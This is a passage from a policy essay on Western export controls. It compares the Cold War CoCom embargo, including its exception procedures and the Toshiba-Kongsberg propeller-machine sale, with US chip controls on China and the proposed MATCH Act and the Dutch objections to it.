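The invasion of Afghanistan also caused an outcry over trucks. During détente in the 1970s, the United States and its allies had approved sales of major automotive plants to the Soviet Union. Soviet units then entered Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had considered nonstrategic. In *Technology Transfers to the Soviets*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly presented the trucks as proof that export controls had failed. During the Polish crisis, the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow* called the control lists "highly deficient" because they left out trucks and pipeline equipment.

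Campaigns like these make officials cautious. Someone who approves a sale that later helps an invasion can expect a congressional hearing, while a needless refusal mostly harms the exporter. Lind and Mastanduno call this a "better safe than sorry" mentality. Weak procedures for removing items from the control list made the problem worse. According to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, there were no deadlines for decontrolling technology that the Soviets could already get elsewhere. Steve Gould, a consultant to the National Academies panel, said the Defense Department had "really sat on that process".

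Domestic politics could loosen controls too. Farmers hated the grain embargo, and Reagan campaigned against it. He lifted it in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. By 1987 Congress and the Commerce Department were trying to relax technology controls. Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defence, complained that "commercial greed" threatened six years of work, as Multinational Monitor (1987) reported.

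### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", with strict controls on a few critical technologies and open trade in the rest. But the first rules were already broad. Vaughan and Feng (2022) noted in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* that the rules even restricted US citizens and permanent residents from working in China's chip industry.

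| Date | Main changes | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and work by Americans in China's chip industry | To keep China behind in advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds, licence requirements for 43 more countries, and dozens more controls on equipment and materials | Firms had designed chips to comply with the first rules, and others were using foreign subsidiaries |
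| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, software tools and 24 more types of equipment, with a much wider foreign direct product rule | Chinese firms were buying through third countries and using uncontrolled tools |
| Spring 2025 | Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip and on chip design software | Trade dispute with China |
| By August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 and the software again | Reportedly, China's agreement to ease its controls on critical minerals |

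High-bandwidth memory supplies data to AI processors quickly. Before December 2024, Chinese firms could still buy it in large volumes because the controls focused on the processors. To comply with the earlier rules, Nvidia had designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

Lind and Mastanduno find all three Cold War causes at work again. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes many technology firms possible suppliers to its army. Washington has put firms on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over dealings with Iran, repression of the Uyghurs and activity in the South China Sea. It added six aerospace firms after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Republicans in Congress accused the Biden administration of leaving loopholes. A former Biden official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard," meaning the range of technologies under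 control.

These causes explain the blacklist better than the chip rules. The 2023 and 2024 updates were mainly meant to stop firms from evading the original controls, and they changed the rules' coverage much more than their central aim. One expert cited in the article estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to match 1,000 of its H100s. If officials ban the H800, they have to decide what to do about the next chip down, as they did with personal computers. Controls could expand this way without a crisis or a campaign in Congress, which makes the warning about expanding lists more persuasive.

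### Is growth a law or a phase?

CoCom's members cut its lists in 1954 and 1958, and again in 1990 as communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed, so the lists did not grow steadily. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after its members settled on a narrow embargo.

In 1969 the National Security Council ordered officials to shorten the American export control list to match CoCom's, except for goods that only the United States made. According to the National Academies, Nixon then blocked several of the reductions because he wanted Soviet concessions in return.

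Crises lengthened the CoCom lists and commercial pressure later shortened them, so the record looks more like a cycle than a fixed rule. Vaughan and Feng say that this pressure eventually forced Washington to accept a much shorter list than it wanted. Allies could exert that pressure because additions needed their consent. Additions to the American chip rules don't need allied consent, so one of the old restraints is weaker. This counts against the advice to avoid a formal regime, since a committee whose members could refuse additions might keep the list shorter than Washington would alone.

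The need for regular renewal also used to restrain export controls. Congress had to renew the 1949 law every few years, and it rewrote it in 1969 and 1979. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, so controls can now continue without a vote.

Counting the entries on a control list doesn't show whether today's growth is permanent, just as it didn't show how much trade the 1954 cuts freed. CoCom's members also requested thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, so they withheld less than the full list. Controls can expand without new entries. The National Academies found that controls reached a growing share of American exports as civilian industry overtook the military in many advanced technologies.

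The share of trade that needs a licence and the share of applications that officials refuse would be better measures. For AI chips, the most useful measure is the gap between the control threshold and the best chips on the market. If officials don't raise the threshold as chips improve, the rules cover more of the market each year.

The reasons for removing controls also matter. Releasing the H20 because a review had found it militarily unimportant would suggest that the system can correct itself, while releasing it in exchange for minerals suggests only that Washington will trade controls for something it wants more. Without pruning, a list can last for decades. The Pentagon's critical technologies list continued for two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, until the department cut the list's funding in 2011 and updates stopped, according to DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine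 Requirement for Critical Technologies List*.

A major crisis would be the hardest test of whether control lists grow as a rule. Mastanduno expects that a Chinese move against Taiwan would bring intense pressure to deny China almost everything. The Korean War lists did not outlast that crisis by many years. If the controls added in a Taiwan crisis did, the case that lists grow as a rule would be much stronger.

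Charles Wessner (2026) recommends a similar policy for a different reason in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a September report for the Washington think tank CSIS. He argues that controls can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Lind also wants the United States to invest during the delay. But even a short list enforced by every ally would have the limit Wessner describes, because a delayed rival can still catch up.

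## The case for compelling allies to match American controls

Advocates of a new CoCom want allied governments to agree on controls and then apply them together. Some members of Congress think this takes too long. Under their plan, the United States would set the minimum level of control and give allies a few months to match it. If an ally did not, American law would apply directly to what that ally's firms sell.

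The strongest evidence for compelling allies to match American controls is that Chinese firms stockpiled older ASML lithography machines before the Dutch licence requirement of September 2024. When controls need every ally's consent, the government with the most to lose decides when they start. The United States can act without that consent because advanced chipmaking machines from other countries usually contain American parts or depend on American technology.

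### How American law reaches a foreign machine

Two rules extend American licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad. The de minimis rule depends on what a product contains, and the foreign direct product rule depends on how its maker designed and produced it.

Suppose a Dutch company sells an immersion lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker for $60 million. The machine contains $6 million in American parts that would need a licence if shipped to China on their own. These figures are invented, but ASML does get light sources for such machines from a subsidiary in San Diego.

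Under the de minimis rule, the company divides the value of the controlled American parts by the price of the machine, which gives 10 per cent. This is below the usual threshold of 25 per cent for China, so the machine falls outside American jurisdiction. If officials set the threshold at zero, as they already have for some chipmaking equipment, one controlled part puts the whole machine under American jurisdiction.

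The share of value doesn't matter under the foreign direct product rule, which has two tests:

1. **Product:** The machine must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose main equipment is.
2. **Destination:** The machine must be going to a country, buyer or use that the rule names.

If the machine meets both tests, the Dutch company needs an American licence, even though the machine never enters the United States.

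A machine can also come under American law because of the chips inside it. Chip factories almost everywhere use some American tools or design software. All three versions of the bill now before Congress therefore presume that any chip in a foreign machine has an American link. A Japanese company could replace every American part in an etching machine and still need an American licence because of a controller chip.

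American officials can penalise ASML for breaking the rules, even though they cannot inspect its factory whenever they like. They can also forbid American suppliers from providing parts for machines bound for China.

Washington already has these powers, but its current rules exempt much of the equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. The new bill would require officials to end such exemptions if an ally's controls fell short.

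### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026. Eleven days later, Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), with co-sponsors including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. Baumgartner then offered a softer version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), whose text is dated 20 April.

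All three versions would control chipmaking equipment that China cannot yet replace. A type of machine qualifies if it falls under American jurisdiction and no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in large volumes. These countries are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus Cuba in the original House bill. Under the Senate bill, which defines the test most precisely, a machine made in these countries counts only if production is enough to meet 75 per cent of their demand and advanced chipmakers elsewhere are at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

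Each version also has a minimum list. In both original bills, the list includes every deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machine, regardless of precision, and certain etching and metal deposition tools. The substitute relies more on existing entries in the American control list, but it applies the lithography entry more broadly, without some of its technical limits.

The original bills base controls on Chinese production as of the day the law takes effect, so equipment would stay controlled even if China later learned to make it. The substitute drops that date, which would let officials release some equipment at their annual review. This partly answers the complaint that control lists only grow, although the minimum list would remain.

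Covered machines could not go to any factory in China except existing plants owned by foreign companies. This exception protects the Chinese factories of South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers. Stricter rules would apply to certain Chinese companies and to factories that make advanced chips, which could not receive anything subject to American law, including ordinary machines and spare parts.

The original House bill names fifteen companies. Five make or design chips: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The other ten, including NAURA, AMEC and SMEE, supply China's chip factories with equipment. The list appears in the bill's non-binding findings, but the binding definitions cover Huawei, Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker. They also cover SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an earlier law, and any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of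 these firms. The substitute drops the fifteen names and the clause on partners, but still covers Chinese toolmakers and, through the earlier law, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

The bill's most unusual provision deals with machines China has already bought. Lithography and etching tools need regular calibration, repairs and software updates, often from the manufacturer's engineers. A servicing ban could reduce the value of a stockpile, which a ban on new sales cannot do. Both original bills would require a licence for servicing at the restricted factories, including remote help and training, and would require officials to refuse it. The substitute requires a licence but drops the explicit instruction to refuse.

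### The deadline and the automatic extension

The original House bill gives officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. They must start talks with allied supplier countries immediately and brief Congress on the talks after 90 days. By day 150 they must either certify that every supplier country has adopted matching controls or list the countries that have not. American jurisdiction then extends to equipment from the listed countries.

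Officials could delay this once, by up to 90 days. They would have to certify that the delay served national security and that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

| | House bill | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms named in the findings | 15 | 5 | None |
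| Time for diplomacy | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on licences for sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Denial | Denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

The Senate bill would extend the controls less automatically than either House version. Under the House versions, officials would have to extend the controls unless they could certify that the allies had complied. Under the Senate bill, officials must first certify, for each country, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security. If talks were going well on day 150, officials might not be able to truthfully certify this, and the bill doesn't specify what would happen once the waiver ran out.

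American officials could lift the US controls after an ally adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. Lenient licensing counts as weakening under the substitute, so American officials would keep reviewing Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions after those governments complied.

CoCom members reviewed one another's sensitive sales and could object to American ones. The MATCH Act gives allies no such right. In December 2026 the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should face stricter rules than Nvidia.

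### Why a threat might produce agreement

Without a deadline, a government can gain from slow talks because its companies keep selling until the talks end. The MATCH Act would take away most of that gain. If the Netherlands refused to match American controls, ASML would still lose the sales, because American rules would cover them. The Dutch government could choose only whether Dutch or American officials handled the licences, and most governments would prefer to use their own.

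The sponsors present the extension of American jurisdiction as a last resort. The Senate bill's findings call a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and mention "positive incentives". But the bill only requires officials to assess possible incentives and brief Congress on them, so an ally deciding whether to cooperate would face a definite penalty for refusing without knowing whether it would be rewarded for agreeing.

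The threat is fairly credible because ASML and the Japanese toolmakers have American suppliers and customers they cannot easily give up. It would be less credible if it meant cutting ASML off from American parts altogether, since American chipmakers need ASML's machines. The bill avoids that by letting officials restrict only the parts that go into machines for China.

The State Department's 1950 case against coercing allies is weaker today in one respect, because ASML's machines contain American technology. But a reluctant ally could still enforce the controls half-heartedly. Even if ASML complied, American officials would depend on Dutch customs officers and prosecutors to detect hidden sales and smuggled parts.

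The sponsors' other argument is fairness to American toolmakers. All three versions aim for "a level global playing field". The substitute also forbids any use of the waiver that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The fairness argument is strong for etching and deposition tools, where Japan's Tokyo Electron can fill Chinese orders that American companies must refuse.

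Fairness does little to justify the controls on ASML, because no American company makes competing immersion lithography machines, and ASML's rivals are the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The case for restricting ASML therefore has to rest on security. The sponsors wrote American commercial advantage into the bill, which gives allies a reason to doubt that security is the real motive, a doubt that was already common abroad.

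### The Dutch response

On 18 November, IO+ reported that the Dutch government had formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risk (*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, the lower house of parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026), which left room for a weaker version.

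Parliament then wrote to Congress, an approach that Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) described as unusually direct. In the letter, parliament argued that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen if ASML had less money for research, or if foreign manufacturers began to avoid American technology. Manufacturers would need years to do that, however, because the bill covers even machines whose only American link is a chip.

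Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the plan "extremely unwise" while standing beside French President Emmanuel Macron. On 4 December he announced that the cabinet would also write to Congress (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, then cut short a trip to Qatar to lobby in Washington. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). The country also has a financial stake, since Chinese customers have provided about a fifth of ASML's net revenue.

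The sovereignty objection doesn't depend on how dangerous the machines are. The Dutch government already restricts some of ASML's sales to China and could decide to restrict more, but it objects to an American law that would make that decision in advance. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, likewise said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

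So far, the threat seems to have encouraged some cooperation, but not the nationwide ban that the bill demands. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, in June 2026. Darroch reports that the government hoped this would convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions were unnecessary. In November Sjoerdsma said talks with Washington were going well. But the threat has also united the Dutch cabinet and parliament against the bill and led them to seek support from France and the EU. A Dutch minister who later agreed to similar controls would have to explain why this was not a surrender.

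### Is 150 days enough?

The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, has argued that the MATCH Act's 150 days is very little time, since governments took almost three years to negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement. The comparison is a little unfair because Wassenaar was a new organisation with dozens of members, including Russia, while the bill concerns the few countries that make advanced chipmaking equipment.

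The Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023 are a closer comparison. Japan's took effect about nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Netherlands' about eleven months after. Both covered fewer machines than the MATCH Act would. Both countries would have missed the original bill's deadline, even with the full waiver. The substitute allows up to 300 days, a limit Japan would have met and the Netherlands would have missed by about a month.

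A longer deadline would give allied legislatures more time to act, but it would also give Chinese buyers more time to stockpile. The bill would make the coming restrictions public while leaving many sales legal for months. Its waiver provisions require officials to report on their efforts to prevent stockpiling, but the bill would not freeze sales immediately.

### Progress in Congress

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July 2026 some lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills often try to attach them to it. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip-export bills, which according to Faisal was the last approval needed.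 The main one was the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The MATCH Act's place in the package was less secure. IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for further limits on China's access to advanced chip technology. Darroch had reported a day earlier that Congress was due to vote later in December, while both houses still had a Republican majority.

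## Did unanimity hold the members together?

Any CoCom member could block a decision by objecting, and people who draw lessons from CoCom disagree about whether that helped. Advocates of a new CoCom want governments to agree on controls, while supporters of the MATCH Act would not wait for every ally's consent. Lind and Mastanduno see the many exceptions that members granted one another as a sign of failing discipline.

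Under CoCom's unanimity rule, a decision required only that no member dissent, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explained. A government could therefore let a proposal through without supporting it. The members used this rule for changes to the control lists, individual sales and the choice of target countries.

### How members changed the list

CoCom's members completed seven reviews of the control lists between 1954 and 1975. An eighth was under way when the Office of Technology Assessment published *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of its first study of East-West trade. For the 1979 review, governments had to propose additions and deletions at least four months in advance. Other governments could then make counterproposals, but only on items already raised. Delegates negotiated in two rounds. After the first, they circulated a draft of everything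 they had agreed on, and reopening an item required the support of two countries. The new list took effect 60 days after the members accepted it.

In Washington, groups of specialists from several departments prepared the American position. For each item they asked who else could make it, how armed forces might use it, and whether Soviet engineers could learn to build it by taking one apart. The groups tended to disband between reviews, which delayed the American proposals for the next review.

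Removing an item from the list required unanimity, just as adding one did, so an item stayed until every government agreed to remove it. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, whose estimates appear in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, counted 285 embargoed items in January 1952. Cuts in 1954 and 1958 reduced the number to 118, but it had risen to 161 by August 1965. It then changed little, and was 149 in March 1976. In 1978 the US government told Congress that most changes to the list only updated technical descriptions.

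In 1987, a National Academies panel argued in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that CoCom should not require unanimity to remove items from its control list. The panel accepted that new controls needed every member's consent, since every member would have to enforce them. But it argued that if one government could keep an old control in place, the others would support it in name only and enforce it badly. The members argued for ten years over which computers to control before they agreed to release the less powerful ones. The panel suggested that some of the least sensitive entries should expire unless members justified them again.

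### The three grades of control

The members could also make exceptions for particular sales, which was easier than changing the list. By the 1980s listed goods fell into three grades, based largely on their technical performance.

| Grade | What the exporting government had to do |
|---|---|
| National discretion | Decide the application itself and notify CoCom |
| Favourable consideration | Submit the sale to CoCom, where members were inclined to approve it if the buyer and use were suitable |
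| General exception | Submit the sale for full review, with a presumption of refusal and a veto for every member |

Governments often disagreed about how to classify a product. One might approve a computer at its own discretion while another thought the same model needed the whole committee's consent. According to the National Academies, American firms in doubt tended to ask for permission or turn the order down, while foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods.

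### From application to licence

A sale that needed a general exception went through these steps:

1. The exporter applied to its own government, which decided whether to support the sale.
2. That government sent the request to Paris with details of the product, the buyer and the intended use.
3. The other governments studied it at home. In Washington the State Department consulted the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with advice from the CIA, and passed disagreements up to more senior committees. Smaller countries often relied on advisers from industry.
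4. Delegates took up requests at a weekly meeting. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, followed by an automatic two-week extension if they had not. After that, the requesting government could allow more time, a week at a time.
5. Members approved the sale, refused it or asked for changes, such as less powerful equipment or limits on its use.
6. If nobody objected, the exporter's government issued the licence under its own law.

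The best-known exception of the 1970s involved Bryant Grinder, an American company that made machines for grinding precision ball bearings. The Nixon administration let it sell them to the Soviet Union, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the machines probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. GAO, Congress's audit office, later reviewed what was evidently the same sale and found that the Commerce Department had granted the licences in 1972, in effect overturning its own 1961 decision to revoke similar ones. The case is better evidence of a change in US policy than of how the committee worked.

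*Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes a West German reactor sale that shows more clearly how the committee worked. In 1973 West Germany and the Soviet Union settled the economic terms for a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad. Kraftwerk Union, a joint company of Siemens and AEG-Telefunken, would build the plant, and the Soviets would supply West Germany with electricity from it. Nuclear reactors were on CoCom's atomic energy list, so West Germany needed the other members' consent.

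The United States and Britain objected in Paris in January 1975, arguing that the Soviet Union had never agreed to let international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities. American officials also raised concerns about the security risks of selling nuclear technology. The West Germans replied that the Soviets already had nuclear power. But West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared that Washington might cut off the supply.

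In March 1976 the West German government announced that the project would not go ahead. It blamed a disagreement with Moscow over electricity for West Berlin, though many people suspected that American objections had stopped it. West German officials and businessmen later disagreed about whether CoCom had finally approved the sale. There was also talk of commercial rivalry, because the American company Westinghouse competed with Kraftwerk Union and was reportedly interested in the Soviet contract. If American objections did stop the sale, there was no recorded refusal, and the uranium may have mattered as much as the veto.

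### How many exceptions there were

Members requested exceptions "into the thousands annually" during détente, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. That overstates it. Cupitt and McIntyre's figures for 1974 to 1977 range from just over 1,000 requests a year to just under 1,800:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending | US share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 | 41% |
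| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 | 44% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 | 43% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 | 39% |

An American official gave Congress other figures, of 886 approvals in 1977 and 1,035 in 1978, when 500 were American. By either count, the government that pressed hardest for a strict embargo was also the main source of requests for exceptions to it. One reason was that computers made up much of the list, and American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many of them. Approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

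The committee refused no more than 3.4 per cent of requests in any of these years, but that figure leaves out any applications that governments rejected at home and any awkward sales that they kept from the committee. The totals by value also differ greatly from the counts. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved. One or two large deals may account for most of the withdrawn value, but some governments probably withdrew requests because they expected a refusal.

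### Why the United States carried more weight

The members had equal votes but used them very differently. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, judged that the United States used its veto more than any other member. Cupitt and McIntyre counted no refusals of the United States' own requests between 1974 and 1977, although their figures by value include about $30,000 of refused American goods.

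The allies had little reason to retaliate, because most of them wanted looser controls. A veto over an individual sale helps whichever government wants the strictest embargo, since the goods stay embargoed unless everyone agrees to release them. When the proposal is to control something new, a veto instead helps the government that wants the fewest controls.

American officials could also hold up a sale without rejecting it. GAO examined 76 requests that reached Washington in 1977 and found that the United States reserved its position on more cases than other members did, and for longer. American delegates in Paris often couldn't explain the delay, and some officials at home didn't know that CoCom had deadlines. CoCom approval also delayed American exporters, adding an average of 40 days to most of their cases.

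Re-export licences gave Washington a second way to stop a sale. A French company that wanted to resell a product bought under an American licence had to apply to the Commerce Department again, as though it were an American firm. French officials complained that this let Washington delay French exports while American companies sold through their European subsidiaries. West German officials said that the department sometimes refused for political reasons they could not predict. They were baffled when President Carter refused in July 1978 to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, and then reversed himself in April 1979. The contract eventually went to a French company.

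The United States also had a much larger export control staff, which may be why it made more proposals at list reviews, according to a National Academies panel. The panel found that many other governments mostly reacted to those proposals. These governments' reliance on industry advisers also fed suspicion that they were passing commercial information to their own companies. The panel wanted CoCom to have more technical staff of its own, so that smaller members could judge cases without asking firms that might compete for the sale.

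The United States could not add an item to CoCom's lists over an ally's objection. If its proposal failed, it could only control the item on its own. In the late 1970s, GAO found 38 categories of industrial goods that the United States controlled and its allies had no obligation to restrict.

In 1962 Washington wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. It knew that Britain would veto an embargo in CoCom, so it got one through NATO instead, but it still needed other governments to enforce the ban. The West German government made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy also sold pipe, as did Japan, which was not in NATO. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production.

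### Safety valve or leak?

Exceptions made it easier for members to accept a list they could not shorten. A government under pressure from an exporter could ask the committee to allow a single sale, without leaving the committee or breaking its rules. If the committee refused, a member could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead anyway, but a State Department official said members had done so only about twelve times in thirty years. In the 1950s exceptions also helped Washington avoid a confrontation by giving the president grounds to continue aid that the Battle Act would otherwise have required him to stop.

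Interviews for *Multilateral Export Control Policy* support this view. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan complained about American delays and motives, and the French wanted general guidelines instead of case-by-case reviews. But none of the three governments wanted to abolish CoCom. West German officials thought it made other suppliers more careful, and one French official called it a useful "brake on technology transfer". The sample was not representative, though the interviewers found the answers very similar.

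Lind and Mastanduno see the same period as one of decline. As the United States asked for more exceptions, so did other members, some of which at times ignored CoCom. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than prices. Dollar totals also don't measure the military harm from a sale like Bryant's, which could matter more than a far larger order for office computers.

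The 1980s offer a partial test of whether exceptions held CoCom together. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its allies to stop granting general exceptions for the Soviet Union. CoCom did not break up, and in January 1982 its members held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years and reaffirmed the committee's aims. This suggests that exceptions were not all that held it together. The test is only partial because the members still had other ways to relieve the pressure. They went on granting exceptions for China, which became the main subject of American requests, and in the mid-1980s they took the less powerful computers off the list.

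The exceptions therefore probably helped to preserve the coalition, but a shared fear of the Soviet Union mattered more. The National Academies thought this fear explained why CoCom revived in the 1980s despite a recession and several trade disputes. How far the exceptions weakened the embargo depends on which goods the members released, and that is hard to judge because the files are closed.

The American record damaged trust. The National Academies panel found no evidence that the United States used exceptions to gain an unfair commercial advantage, but many people abroad believed that it did. That suspicion was bound to arise when the United States blocked other countries' sales while submitting hundreds of its own exception requests every year.

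### Waivers for chip plants in China

Washington has also made exceptions to its chip controls for allied companies. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory chip makers, and TSMC all have factories in China that need American equipment. The United States at first exempted these factories from the October 2022 restrictions. In 2023 it expanded its "validated end-user" programme, which let approved factories receive most American goods, software and technology without individual licences.

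The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this arrangement in August 2025 (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). The bureau argued that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It planned to license what the foreign companies needed to run their existing plants, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. Fortune (2025) reported a few days later that officials had also withdrawn the waiver for TSMC's plant in Nanjing.

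Annual licences replaced the waivers. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 at the end of December 2025, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC also received one for Nanjing, according to Cao (2025) in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*. The new licences limit quantities, and the companies have to plan factories that run for decades around permission that lasts a year. In August 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were nevertheless spending more on upgrades to their Chinese production lines, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. Either the ban on upgrades permits some upgrades, or the companies were counting on equipment that it doesn't cover.

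SK Hynix has been arguing with Washington over what counts as expansion. The company wants to install equipment in an empty part of its Dalian factory, which it describes as using an existing cleanroom. American officials see a possible capacity increase or upgrade (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Executives from Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November (AsiaOne, 2026, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*). The department neither approved the licences nor formally refused them. It was also still negotiating with the company over a separate licence to maintain the plant in 2027.

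Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two factories in New York state, but only if Washington approved the Dalian equipment. By 4 December, Washington still had not granted the licences and Solidigm had dropped the plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A weak market for flash memory also contributed.

CoCom exporters faced similar delays, but the procedure was different. If South Korea had belonged to a similar committee, its government would have presented the request and could have asked for a decision at the weekly meeting. Instead, SK Hynix negotiates with the Commerce Department, which can change the terms every year without South Korea's consent. This arrangement limits the company's losses for a while but gives the South Korean government little reason to adopt the American controls as its own.

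## Could members police their own firms? The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

CoCom's vetoes and exception requests covered only sales that companies described truthfully. In 1981 a Japanese company and a Norwegian one agreed to sell the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers, and both lied to their governments about the exports. CoCom never voted on the sale, because the false papers described machines too simple to need its consent. The public did not learn the truth until 1987.

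### The Soviet order

The affair seems to have begun with espionage. A spy ring run by John Walker, an American sailor who pleaded guilty in 1985 to passing navy secrets to the KGB, alerted the Soviets to how well the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the Soviet Union then searched the West for tools to make quieter propellers. This law review article relies heavily on newspaper reports and speeches in Congress, so some details are less certain than others.

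In early 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine's catalogue included the MBP-110, a propeller milling machine that cost $4 million to $5 million. Kongsberg Trading, a branch of Norway's state-owned arms maker, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, would supply the computers to guide it.

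The parties signed five contracts in 1981. In the first, the Soviets ordered four milling machines through the trading company C. Itoh, with spare parts and service for five years. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it had used C. Itoh, its regular export broker, to avoid making licensing officials suspicious. Kongsberg signed one contract with the Soviets for its NC-2000 controller and another with Toshiba Machine, which would fit the controllers before shipment. The last two contracts covered Wako Koeki's finder's fees. At catalogue prices, the four machines were worth $16 million to $20 million.

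### What the machines could do

An axis is one direction in which a machine can slide or turn the cutting tool or the workpiece. A machine with two axes can cut only fairly simple shapes. A propeller blade twists from hub to tip and curves on both faces, so the cutter has to keep tilting as it moves. The MBP-110 had nine independently controlled axes, so a computer could guide the cutter along these surfaces. This left less for workers to grind by hand and made the blades smoother and more uniform.

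This matters because a submarine's propeller makes two distinctive sounds. The first comes from cavitation, in which a fast-moving blade lowers the pressure of the water around it, and bubbles form and collapse noisily. A more accurately made blade can turn faster before this starts. The second is a regular pulse, which each blade makes as it cuts through the uneven wake behind the hull. Designers can soften the pulse with more complicated blade shapes, but these are harder to manufacture.

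Sound travels a long way under water. Ira Dyer, a professor of ocean engineering, said listeners off Virginia could hear a single watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar.

### How the false papers worked

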